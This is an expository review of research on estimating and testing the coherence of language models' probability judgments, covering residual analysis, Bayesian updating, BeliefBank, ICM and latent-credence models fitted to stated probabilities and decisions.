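In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied these checks from psychology to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, technology and society, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "A and not B". They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero if the answers follow the rules of probability.

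The deviations followed the same pattern as in people. They were near zero for identities with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms and grew with the imbalance, as the noise model predicts. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. A model that answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern, so Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question repeatedly. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%.

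Zhu and Griffiths favour another explanation of the pull towards the middle, called the Bayesian Sampler. In this account, the reasoner draws N mental samples of the event and combines them with a prior assumption centred on 50%, whose strength is β. The expected report is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

If we write d for β/(N + 2β), this becomes (1 − 2d)p + d, the formula of the noise model. Average reports therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. Zhu and Griffiths prefer theirs because they see parallels between Bayesian inference and the way language models predict text. An observer who only wants the credence needn't choose between them, since both recover it from the average report in the same way.

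### Separating persistent incoherence from noise

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a rule that requires several judgments to fit together. The law of total probability states that the credence in X must equal the average of the credences in X under each possible state of affairs z, weighted by how probable each state is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one of Potash's problems, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reader has to judge from the evidence whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, or 30.7%.

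Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the weighted average of its other answers. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds. A model that gave the right component probabilities but answered 40% to the direct question would have a residual of 0.41. Computing a residual doesn't require the correct answers, but they were known for Potash's problems, so Potash could check accuracy separately.

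A residual may arise because the model's answers change with the wording, or because its judgments really don't fit together. To separate the two, Potash put some of the questions in three wordings and treated the residual for question i in wording k as

r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

where μ(i) is the part that persists across wordings and e(i, k) is rewording noise. The variance of the three residuals around their own mean, averaged over questions, gives the noise variance σ². The size of the persistent part comes from

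persistent residual² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − σ²/3

The subtraction is necessary because the mean of three noisy residuals still has a variance of σ²/3, which would otherwise make a coherent but noisy model appear incoherent.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.62 |
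| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.40 |

The mean residual is the average absolute residual on one wording of each question, while the persistent residual is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large values. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the model was almost exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

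GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and similar noise, but they differ in what remains after averaging over wordings. If only noise were present, averaging over three wordings would leave GLM with a typical residual of 0.53/√3, or 0.31. The reported figures imply about 0.33, so noise explains nearly all of it. For Gemini, noise alone would leave 0.29, but the figures imply about 0.40. Averaging over more wordings should therefore bring GLM's answers close to coherence, while Gemini's would settle on values that still conflict. The evidence for this difference is modest, because it comes from 57 problems and the two models' intervals overlap. Potash's data are stronger evidence that Gemini has some persistent incoherence than that it has more than GLM.

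For most models, the persistent part of the residuals varied in direction from question to question, so a fixed correction for the whole model would not remove it. It was also hard to detect with simple checks, because the probabilities that each model gave to a full set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. But on problems that chained several claims together and described the evidence only in words, mean residuals reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. When two wordings of a question led a model to reason for different lengths of time, the longer reasoning was no more coherent.

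Within every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to be less accurate. Those with residuals above 0.5 had errors two to five times as large as those with residuals of at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because if the direct answer and the weighted average are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But the residual doesn't show which one. Among Gemini's most incoherent answers, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. Projecting both models' answers with equal weights ignores this difference, which an observer could discover only on problems with known answers.

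### Coherence after new evidence

Bayes' rule provides another constraint because it connects credences before and after new evidence. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a patient has kidney disease, and reports that a test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. After a positive result, its credence should be 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 56%. If the model reports 75%, the observer could lower that figure to 56%. But 75% would be coherent if the model had given a false positive rate of 13% instead of 30%, so the observer could change that rate instead.

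Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured such discrepancies for several methods of having a model update on evidence. They compared its updated credences with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated priors and likelihoods. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to use a learned shortcut, which often performed better on the task than the exact calculation. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are partly wrong. In the kidney example, the 75% might reflect what the model has learned from many case reports, while its figure for healthy people is a poor guess. Lowering the 75% to 56% would then make the better estimate less accurate because of the error in the poor guess.

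Larger models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). Reasoning before answering also helps. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues combined a model's own ratings of how well each answer fitted each animal and compared the result with the model's overall judgment. All five models they tested diverged from Bayes' rule after a few questions when they answered without reasoning, but Google's Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions when it reasoned first.

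The twenty-questions result fits the same researchers' finding that the stronger models' forecasts were mostly coherent within one conversation but not across separate ones. Filbry and colleagues therefore accept the probabilities from one conversation as a valid distribution, which is reasonable for an AI scientist that does all its work in that conversation. An observer who wants the model's credence in general has a harder task, because two conversations can produce sets of probabilities that are each coherent but disagree with each other.

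### Repairing yes-or-no answers

Researchers applied the same idea to yes-or-no answers before chatbots became common. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) added a store of past answers, called the BeliefBank, to a language model. Each entry has a statement, a label of true or false, and a strength between 0 and 1. A list of constraints connects the entries. For example, if a poodle is a dog, then it is also an animal. *BeliefBank* (2021) gives each constraint a penalty for breaking it. A program called a solver then looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty.

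Suppose a model answers that a penguin is a bird (strength 0.9), that it doesn't have feathers (0.5) and that it has fur (0.3). The constraints are that birds have feathers (weight 1.0) and that nothing has both feathers and fur (0.8). The penalty for a set of labels is the sum of the strengths of the answers it changes and the weights of the constraints it breaks. The table lists four of the eight possible sets. The other four have penalties of at least 1.2.

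| Bird | Feathers | Fur | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best solution is the one that changes answers with the lowest total strength. Here it changes both weak answers and keeps the strong one, which gives a penguin with feathers and no fur. But if the model had been a little more confident about the fur, with a strength of 0.5 rather than 0.3, the two weak answers would total 1.0. The best solution would then be to deny that a penguin is a bird, an answer with a strength of 0.9, because two errors that agree with each other can together outweigh a correct answer held more strongly than either.

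The system could also put stored answers in the prompt and ask a question again, so that the model might correct its mistake. ConCoRD, a 2022 method, removed the need to write the constraints by hand. It used a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, to estimate how consistent candidate answers were with each other. A solver then chose the best combination.

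These methods aimed to make answers more accurate and more consistent. *BeliefBank* describes its goal as ascribing a clearer notion of belief to a system that includes the constraints and the solver as well as the model. A corrected answer may therefore be something the model would deny in every conversation. An observer using such a method to estimate the model's own beliefs should include only constraints that the model appears to accept.

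### Searching for labels that predict one another

Logical constraints are often too weak to determine the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires only that each pair contain one true and one false statement, so four sets of labels are logically consistent. The paper's method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), chooses among such sets based on how well the model can predict each label from the others.

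To score a set of labels, ICM puts the labelled examples in the model's prompt, leaves one out, and reads off the probability that the model gives to its label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all examples is the mutual predictability of the set. The full score is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

If the model assigns each of the four labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the mutual predictability is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If each probability is only 0.5, it is −2.77. Labels that rate honesty and correct code as more harmless score well because they both follow from the model's ordinary understanding of harmlessness.

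Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight random labels, picks another example, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples. It then resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score has risen. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, which helps it escape a bad start. The separate step for contradictions matters because α usually starts at 50, so a one-unit gain in mutual predictability offsets 50 contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

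They trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising true answers to questions about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
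| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human annotators) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the method doesn't depend on people being able to check the answers. Wen and colleagues also found that models did better with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, which suggests that even ICM's mistakes reflected the model's own understanding of the task. This result is more relevant to estimating beliefs than ICM's accuracy is, though the evidence is indirect.

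ICM's performance came mostly from predictability. Removing the logical constraints made little difference on the questions about misconceptions. But when choosing between replies, ICM without the constraints almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

ICM finds only concepts that the model already associates with the task. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) concludes from theory that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. If the model is wrong about the world, its most mutually predictable labels may well be wrong too. Such errors would be acceptable when estimating beliefs, provided the labels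 follow what the model takes to be true rather than, for example, what it expects most people to say. Either kind of label can score highly if it is easy enough to predict.

ICM also needs more access than the other methods in this section. It uses token probabilities, and its main experiments used models trained only to predict text, while most public chatbots have had further training. An observer with only text could estimate the probabilities by sampling each label many times, but this would take many queries because the training sets had over 2,000 examples and the score changes with every new label. ICM outputs true-or-false labels, so a belief held with 55% confidence looks the same as one held with 99%. Other researchers impose coherence on a model's activations instead.

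### Many coherent sets fit the same answers

In the forecast discussed earlier, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan and an 88% chance that it would not. If Gemini answers direct questions accurately but mishandles negated ones, its credences are 35% and 65%. If only its answer to the negated question is accurate, its credences are 12% and 88%. Projection gives 23.5% and 76.5%. All three pairs are coherent, as is every other pair that sums to 100%.

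The guarantee that projection moves the reports closer to any coherent credences doesn't help us choose between these pairs. Projection reduces the total squared distance here by 0.026 whether Gemini's credence is 12%, 35% or 90%. The coherent estimate nearest to the reports, 23.5%, is the best one only if errors in the two answers are equally likely to be large and equally likely to go in either direction, or if Gemini overstates a forecast and its negation by the same amount. We can't test either assumption with only these two reports. If a model gave coherent but false answers, projection would leave them unchanged, and no inconsistency would reveal the error.

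## Fitting one hidden credence to many kinds of answer

Two conflicting reports fit many different coherent credences. Other kinds of question can narrow the range, because a credence should also affect which bets a model accepts, what it recommends and how it weighs stated costs. Smolin and Wilder ask a language model 16 such questions about each case and look for the single credence that best accounts for all the answers. They judge a credence inferred from some of the answers by how well it predicts the rest. If it predicts them well, the model behaves as if it held a belief about the case.

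### From a hidden credence to an answer

In their statistical model, each case has a latent credence z, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the language model says yes depends on z through

logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Each decision prompt has its own a and b, which stay the same for every case. The slope b describes how sharply the answer depends on the credence. Together, a and b determine the decision threshold, the credence at which yes and no are equally likely, because the right-hand side is zero when logit(z) = −a/b.

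Suppose a prompt tells the model to act if the probability is at least 20%, and the model uses exactly that threshold. With a slope of 3, a is 4.16, and a model with a credence of 0.25, slightly above the threshold, acts 70% of the time. With a slope of 1 it would act only 57% of the time, and with a slope of 20 it would almost always act.

A stated probability follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Its mean is the credence z, and a larger φ means less scatter. If φ is 20, the reports of a model with a credence of 0.25 have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Two of the 16 questions have five ordered answers, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely", so they use four cut-points instead of the single threshold.

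Without restrictions like these, a single number could fit any list of answers, because a number with enough decimal places can store the whole list. For example, 0.1011 could record that the model said yes, no, yes and yes, and a different rule for each prompt could pick out the matching digit. The number would reproduce the answers perfectly without resembling a belief.

Requiring b to be positive rules out this kind of code, because a higher credence must then make every "yes" more likely. The answers must also be independent given z. Once we know the credence, learning that the model accepted a bet should not help us predict whether it would screen the patient. A general dislike of bets doesn't break this rule, because the parameter a can absorb it. But if the model disliked betting on some patients and not others, its answers to the four bets on a patient would agree more often than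 z could explain. These two requirements adapt conditions that *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* derived for agents that roughly maximise expected utility. Setting the mean report equal to z fixes the scale of z, which the yes-or-no answers cannot do.

### Inferring the credence

The observer must first estimate a and b for every decision, along with φ and the distribution of credences across cases. Since z is hidden, Smolin and Wilder compute how probable a patient's 16 answers would be at each possible z, given trial values of the parameters, and average these probabilities, weighting each z by how common it is. They then search for the parameter values that make the answers about all the training patients most probable. The fit doesn't use the patients' actual diagnoses, so the method also works for questions that nobody can settle yet.

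For a new case, they keep the fitted parameters fixed and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the credence can only be 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50, all equally likely at first, and the slope is 3. The model acts when told to act if its credence is above 20%, declines when the threshold is 33%, and uses the thresholds it is given. A credence of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1/3, which is 4/3 times the 20% threshold's odds of 1/4. Raising 4/3 to the power of the slope gives odds of acting of 2.37, or a probability of 0.70.

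| Candidate credence | Chance of acting at 20% | Chance of declining at 33% | Both | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The last column divides each entry in the "Both" column by the column's total. The observer can now predict an answer that the model hasn't given yet. If told to act above 10%, the model should do so with a probability of 92%, up from 82% before the observer saw any answers. Suppose the model also states a probability of 30%, and φ is 20. The posterior probabilities then become 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04, which leaves little doubt about the model's credence.

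Suppose the model instead declines at 20% but acts at 33%, which makes no sense for any fixed credence. When the slopes are equal, the posterior depends only on how many times the model says yes, so the observer would again infer probabilities of 0.11, 0.74 and 0.15. An estimate of z for one case therefore doesn't show whether the model is coherent. But this pair is eight times less probable than the sensible one, and if such pairs were common, the fitted slopes would be lower and the predictions worse. We therefore have to check how well such estimates predict other answers.

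### Predicting answers the observer has not seen

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, models judged whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific domain, they forecast which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

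The 16 prompts asked for a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 decisions. One decision, such as whether to recommend screening, had no stated threshold. The other 12 used the four thresholds given earlier, from 5% to 33.3%, each stated in three ways: as an explicit probability, as a bet and as how many times worse one error is than the other. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

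The researchers used about 64% of the cases to fit the parameters, 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and 20% for testing. In one test, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. In another, they inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgments. They measured success mainly by the concordance index, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5.

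The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed a general ranking of model capability. The method could use only cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable format. This excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, but fewer than 5% of cases in 24 of the 27 combinations of model and domain.

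These tests allowed the observer to learn from earlier examples of each kind of question. Predicting answers to an unfamiliar kind is harder, and Smolin and Wilder attempted it with a stricter formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, while α and β are the same for every prompt. The formula treats a bet at 2 to 1 and an instruction to act above 33.3% as equivalent. The researchers fitted it on two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then tested it on domains left out of the fitting, and finally on a new framing and a new domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of their variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate when both framing and domain changed than when only one did.

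Correctly predicting a model's answers to a new framing is better evidence of belief than predicting its answers to familiar questions. A program that had only learned which patients tend to get a "yes" to a given prompt would have no basis for predicting answers to the new framing. An observer who attributes a credence to the model can predict them by comparing that credence with the threshold implied by the stated payoffs.

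Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on a model's stated probability with predictions based on all its answers except the one being predicted. For the best models, the stated probability alone retained over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For instance, if concordance were 0.88 using the stated probability and 0.92 using the other answers, subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance would give 0.38/0.42, or about 90%. Asking such a model 15 more questions therefore adds little, except a check on whether its stated probability is reliable. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers, and even the full set of answers predicted their behavior less well.

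The strongest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.6 Terra, and the study also tested the smaller Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship of the family, Terra as the mid-priced model, and Luna as the cheapest. If coherence keeps rising with capability, the results probably understate how predictable the strongest models are.

### How contradictory answers can share one credence

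A model can contradict itself even when all its answers are based on one hidden credence. Suppose a model follows its instruction to use a 33% threshold for screening, but accepts a bet at 2 to 1 only if its credence exceeds 50%. Ignoring noise, it would answer as follows for three patients.

| Latent credence | Stated probability | Screen if a missed case costs twice as much? | Accept a bet at 2 to 1? |
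|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | No | Decline |
| 0.40 | 40% | Yes | Decline |
| 0.60 | 60% | Yes | Accept |

The answers conflict for the middle patient, because both decisions should have a threshold of 33%. No credence fits both answers if the model used the thresholds in its instructions. But an observer who had learned the model's actual thresholds from other patients would infer a credence between 0.33 and 0.50, so the conflict would help the observer estimate it.

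Reversals in ranking are harder to explain. If the language model screened patient A but not patient B, and then accepted a bet on B but not on A, a single credence for each patient could explain the answers only through noise. Whether the chance of a "yes" rises smoothly with credence or jumps at a threshold, the patient with the higher credence must be at least as likely to get a "yes" in every framing. The latent-credence model therefore mostly tests whether the language model ranks cases in the same order across questions, rather than whether it applies each instruction correctly.

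Smolin and Wilder found thresholds like those in the table. They compared the fitted thresholds of three models with the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely, and the framing made little difference. Qwen3 32B and especially the small Gemma 3 4B deviated more, and their thresholds differed between supposedly equivalent framings. The threshold for accepting a bet was often higher than for making the same choice in another framing. The researchers note that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. They conclude that weaker models can still have degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities that the models compare with a stated threshold.

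*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more severe contradiction, in which models on a betting market often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. A latent credence could account for a consistent bias against betting on one side. It could not account for a model that became less likely to bet on an event as its credence in the event rose, because the slope must be positive. That behaviour would show up as poor prediction.

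A fitted threshold can also show how a model trades off different errors when the prompt doesn't say how bad each one is. If a model starts recommending screening at a credence of 10%, it acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated such trade-offs from decisions in four medical tasks, using the stated probability as the model's belief. All the models tested had trouble describing the trade-offs that explained their decisions, and had trouble adopting different ones when told to. Asking a model what threshold it uses is therefore a poor substitute for fitting one to its decisions.

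A higher threshold for bets has another possible explanation, which is that offering a bet changes the belief itself. Suppose the offer lowers the model's credence by c in log-odds. The formula for its decision becomes

a + b × (logit(z) − c) = (a − bc) + b × logit(z)

which has the same form as before, with a smaller constant. A threshold of 50% instead of 33% could mean that the model demands odds twice as high before it bets, or that the offer of a bet halves its odds that the patient is ill. The decisions would be identical.

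Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, looked for such shifts in six small open models. They asked each model for a probability from the evidence alone and averaged five answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with a decision and its payoffs, and asked for a probability and a choice. Each answer is partly random, so they estimated how much of the difference would arise from sampling alone and removed it. When the models answered without reasoning, the remaining shift was between 16 and 24 percentage points. With reasoning or a worked example, it was between 10 and 27.

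For these models, the assumption of one fixed credence across framings seems to be false. The same shift in log-odds in every case would do little harm to the predictions, since the parameter a would absorb it. A shift that varied from case to case would act as extra noise and flatten the slope. The experiment measured only the size of the shifts, not whether they had a common direction, so we can't tell from it how much of the higher betting threshold reflects a changed belief. The observer could settle this for a given model by asking for the probability alongside each bet and checking whether it falls.

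### The belief of a model or of one conversation

In the main experiment, the model reasoned from scratch before each of the 16 answers, so z describes what those separate conversations have in common. In their branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder had models answer several times from the same passage of reasoning to measure how much single conversations differ.

The design builds on *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that studying a single chain of reasoning is inadequate because a model could have written many others. The paper measures the influence of a partial chain by repeatedly regenerating what follows it. Smolin and Wilder used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. About half of the variation in reports on the same case came from which passage the model had written.

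That share doesn't measure how large the variation was. If a model's reports on a patient ranged only from 19% to 21%, half of that variation would matter little. To test whether the differences mattered in practice, the researchers sampled 20 passages per case and collected all 16 answers from each. They then inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group, with the evidence coming either from the same passage or from a different passage about the same case. Evidence from a different passage usually still predicted the answers fairly well, but evidence from the same passage generally did better, sometimes by a large margin.

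The two models therefore seem to bring a shared tendency to each case, which their reasoning then pushes up or down. An observer has to decide whether to measure that tendency or the credence in a particular conversation. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points between passages and another 10 between answers from the same passage. Twenty-five answers from one passage would give the credence in that conversation with a standard error of 2 points, but the result would typically be about 10 points from the model's overall average. One answer from each of 25 passages would give the overall average with a standard error of about 3 points, but would reveal little about any particular conversation.

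Which credence to estimate depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding whether to use a model for screening would want the model's average credence across conversations and the spread around it. Someone investigating whether a model lied to a user needs its credence in that conversation, because its reasoning there may have led it to a conclusion it seldom reaches elsewhere.

Philosophers have asked the same question about minds in general. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that the things we talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and are virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory, not abstract models. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise the case against assigning beliefs to the model itself: its weights don't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would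 predict its behaviour. Hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may run on several machines, each of which may be handling many others at the same time.

One alternative is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a conversation share little beyond the transcript and similar weights, which is too thin a connection for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward internal information about the earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what follows the 101st word or word fragment draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This dispute matters less for estimating beliefs, because feeding the same text to the same weights recreates the same internal information. All the branches from one passage therefore start with the same text and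 the same internal information.

Personas complicate the choice further, because a model can adopt different characters in different conversations or switch between them within one. Beckmann and Butlin also consider assigning minds to personas, either within one conversation or across all the conversations where the model adopts the same one. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder asks whether a model whose personas act very differently is a platform for several agents or one agent that plays roles but has beliefs of its own.

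An observer could test these proposals with the latent-credence model by inferring z under one persona and using it to predict decisions under another. If the predictions failed across personas but worked across conversations with the same persona, the persona would be the most useful unit. The branching experiments varied only the reasoning, so they can help decide between the model and the conversation as the unit, but they don't test the persona. Their results favour an intermediate answer, in which a model has a typical credence about a case and each conversation has its own, related credence.

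### What good prediction leaves open

One hidden number per case might predict answers well but still miss something important, so Smolin and Wilder also tried two. The stated probability anchored the first, and the second could push decisions in either direction. The second could have captured, for example, a reluctance to bet on certain patients that was unrelated to how ill they seemed. In a separate change, they replaced the straight line between log-odds and decisions with a spline, here a chain of line segments that could take almost any rising shape. They predicted each answer from the other 15 in all 27 combinations of model and domain, and neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

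This is good evidence that one number is enough for these 16 prompts. But all the prompts about a case concern the same event, and 12 of them differ only in the event's threshold and framing, so there was little variation for a second number to explain. A second number might have been necessary for a wider set of decisions, in which patients' age or the discomfort of a test mattered as well as the chance of disease.

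The choice of thresholds also limits the evidence. They all lie between 5% and 33.3%, so a model with a credence of 0.60 and one with a credence of 0.95 should both say yes to every question about a threshold, bet or cost ratio in the set. With a slope of 3, even the model at 0.60 would act 96% of the time at the highest threshold. The observer must rely almost entirely on the stated judgments to tell the two models apart. The set therefore hardly tests whether reports and choices agree at high credences, though it tests this well at low ones.

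Each case also has only one yes-or-no unknown, which the prompts always describe in the same direction. A model that gave Gemini's conflicting forecasts about Taiwan could still act consistently on each one. If a latent credence were fitted to each forecast separately, both credences would predict the model's behavior well, even though they are incoherent together. A good fit for one proposition therefore doesn't show that the model's credences in different propositions cohere.

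Single decisions also don't test whether a model's credence drifts over repeated answers, as in *From Drift to Coherence*, or whether the model revises it correctly when evidence arrives. Chen and colleagues found that models do this inconsistently. In a long task, a model also chooses which evidence to seek and acts on its earlier conclusions. Smolin and Wilder call decisions beyond the single-shot kind an important subject for future work.

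Even perfect prediction wouldn't show that a single internal state drives all the answers, as the representational view requires. Two answers about a patient may agree only because the model works out each one afresh from the same profile, using similar reasoning. Wilder argues that a system has beliefs only if its behaviour is predictable in the way a rational agent's would be. The restrictions on the latent-credence model express this standard, but they cover only how answers relate to one another, so a language model could satisfy them without a single internal state driving its answers.

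Looking inside a model may not be enough to determine what it believes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A builder who believes a beam is probably sound may accept that it will hold when hanging a lamp from it, but not when standing people under it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. They argue that probes are too coarse to separate the two, since both states can guide outputs and fit together coherently, and that researchers need to vary the stakes and watch what the system does.

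The latent-credence experiments do this to some extent. For the strongest models, a number inferred from plain probability judgments predicted decisions both when a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm and when it was 19 times as bad, as a belief should. The small models whose stated probabilities moved when payoffs appeared look more like systems that accept claims for the purpose at hand. In both experiments, though, the payoffs existed only in the prompt, so neither shows what the models would do if their choices had real consequences.

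## Testing whether a stated probability explains the model's choices

Fitting a latent credence takes many answers about each case. An observer with only a stated probability and one decision per case can still check whether the probability could be the belief behind the decision. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, first released as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) work out what such data can show. The observer asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then looks up the true outcome. The observer doesn't need to know the model's preferences, such as whether it puts more weight on avoiding a missed illness or a false alarm.

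### A choice should not reveal more than the report

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 200 patients. When asked separately for a diagnosis, it classifies half of them as having the disease.

| Model's diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 45 |
| Healthy | 100 | 15 |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 200 patients, or 30%, are ill. But the diagnoses contain information that the reports don't. The model never sees the true outcome, so something in the patients' descriptions must have affected its diagnoses without affecting its reports. If its credence were 30% for every patient, only random variation could lead it to diagnose some and not others, and its diagnoses would be unrelated to which patients were ill.

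Yamin and colleagues therefore require the choice and the outcome to be independent once the report is known, a condition we can call sufficiency. In the example, the model diagnoses 75% of the ill patients and 39% of the healthy ones, although it gave them all the same report. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because an agent's belief about a patient is the only thing about that patient that should affect its choice, however it weighs gains and losses.

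A report can be sufficient without being accurate. If 60 patients in each row had been ill, the report of 30% would have been badly wrong, but the diagnoses would still have added no information to it. A model that reported random numbers and made random diagnoses would also pass the test.

### Choices should shift in one direction

The other condition is monotonicity. With two options, the chance of choosing one over the other must consistently rise or consistently fall as the reported probability rises. A model would break this rule if it diagnosed disease in 20% of the patients to whom it gave a 10% chance of disease, 60% of those at 40%, and 30% of those at 80%. For an agent with fixed preferences, the advantage of diagnosing disease is a straight-line function of its credence, so it can't rise and then fall. The condition allows either direction because the agent's preferences are unknown.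 A model that diagnosed disease less often as its reported probability rose would therefore pass, because its choices would fit a preference for wrong diagnoses.

If the model can also decline to diagnose, it will probably do so most often at middling probabilities, so the share of cases it defers should rise and then fall as the stated probability of illness increases. Yamin and colleagues account for this by giving each option a value d, which measures how much better the option is for the agent when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. For the stated probabilities to explain the model's choices, the average d of those choices must rise with the stated probability. The table uses invented figures, with d set at 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill".

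| Report | Chooses "healthy" | Defers | Chooses "ill" | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.88 |

An observer doesn't know the agent's values of d, so the model passes if any set of values makes the average rise.

### What a model shows by passing

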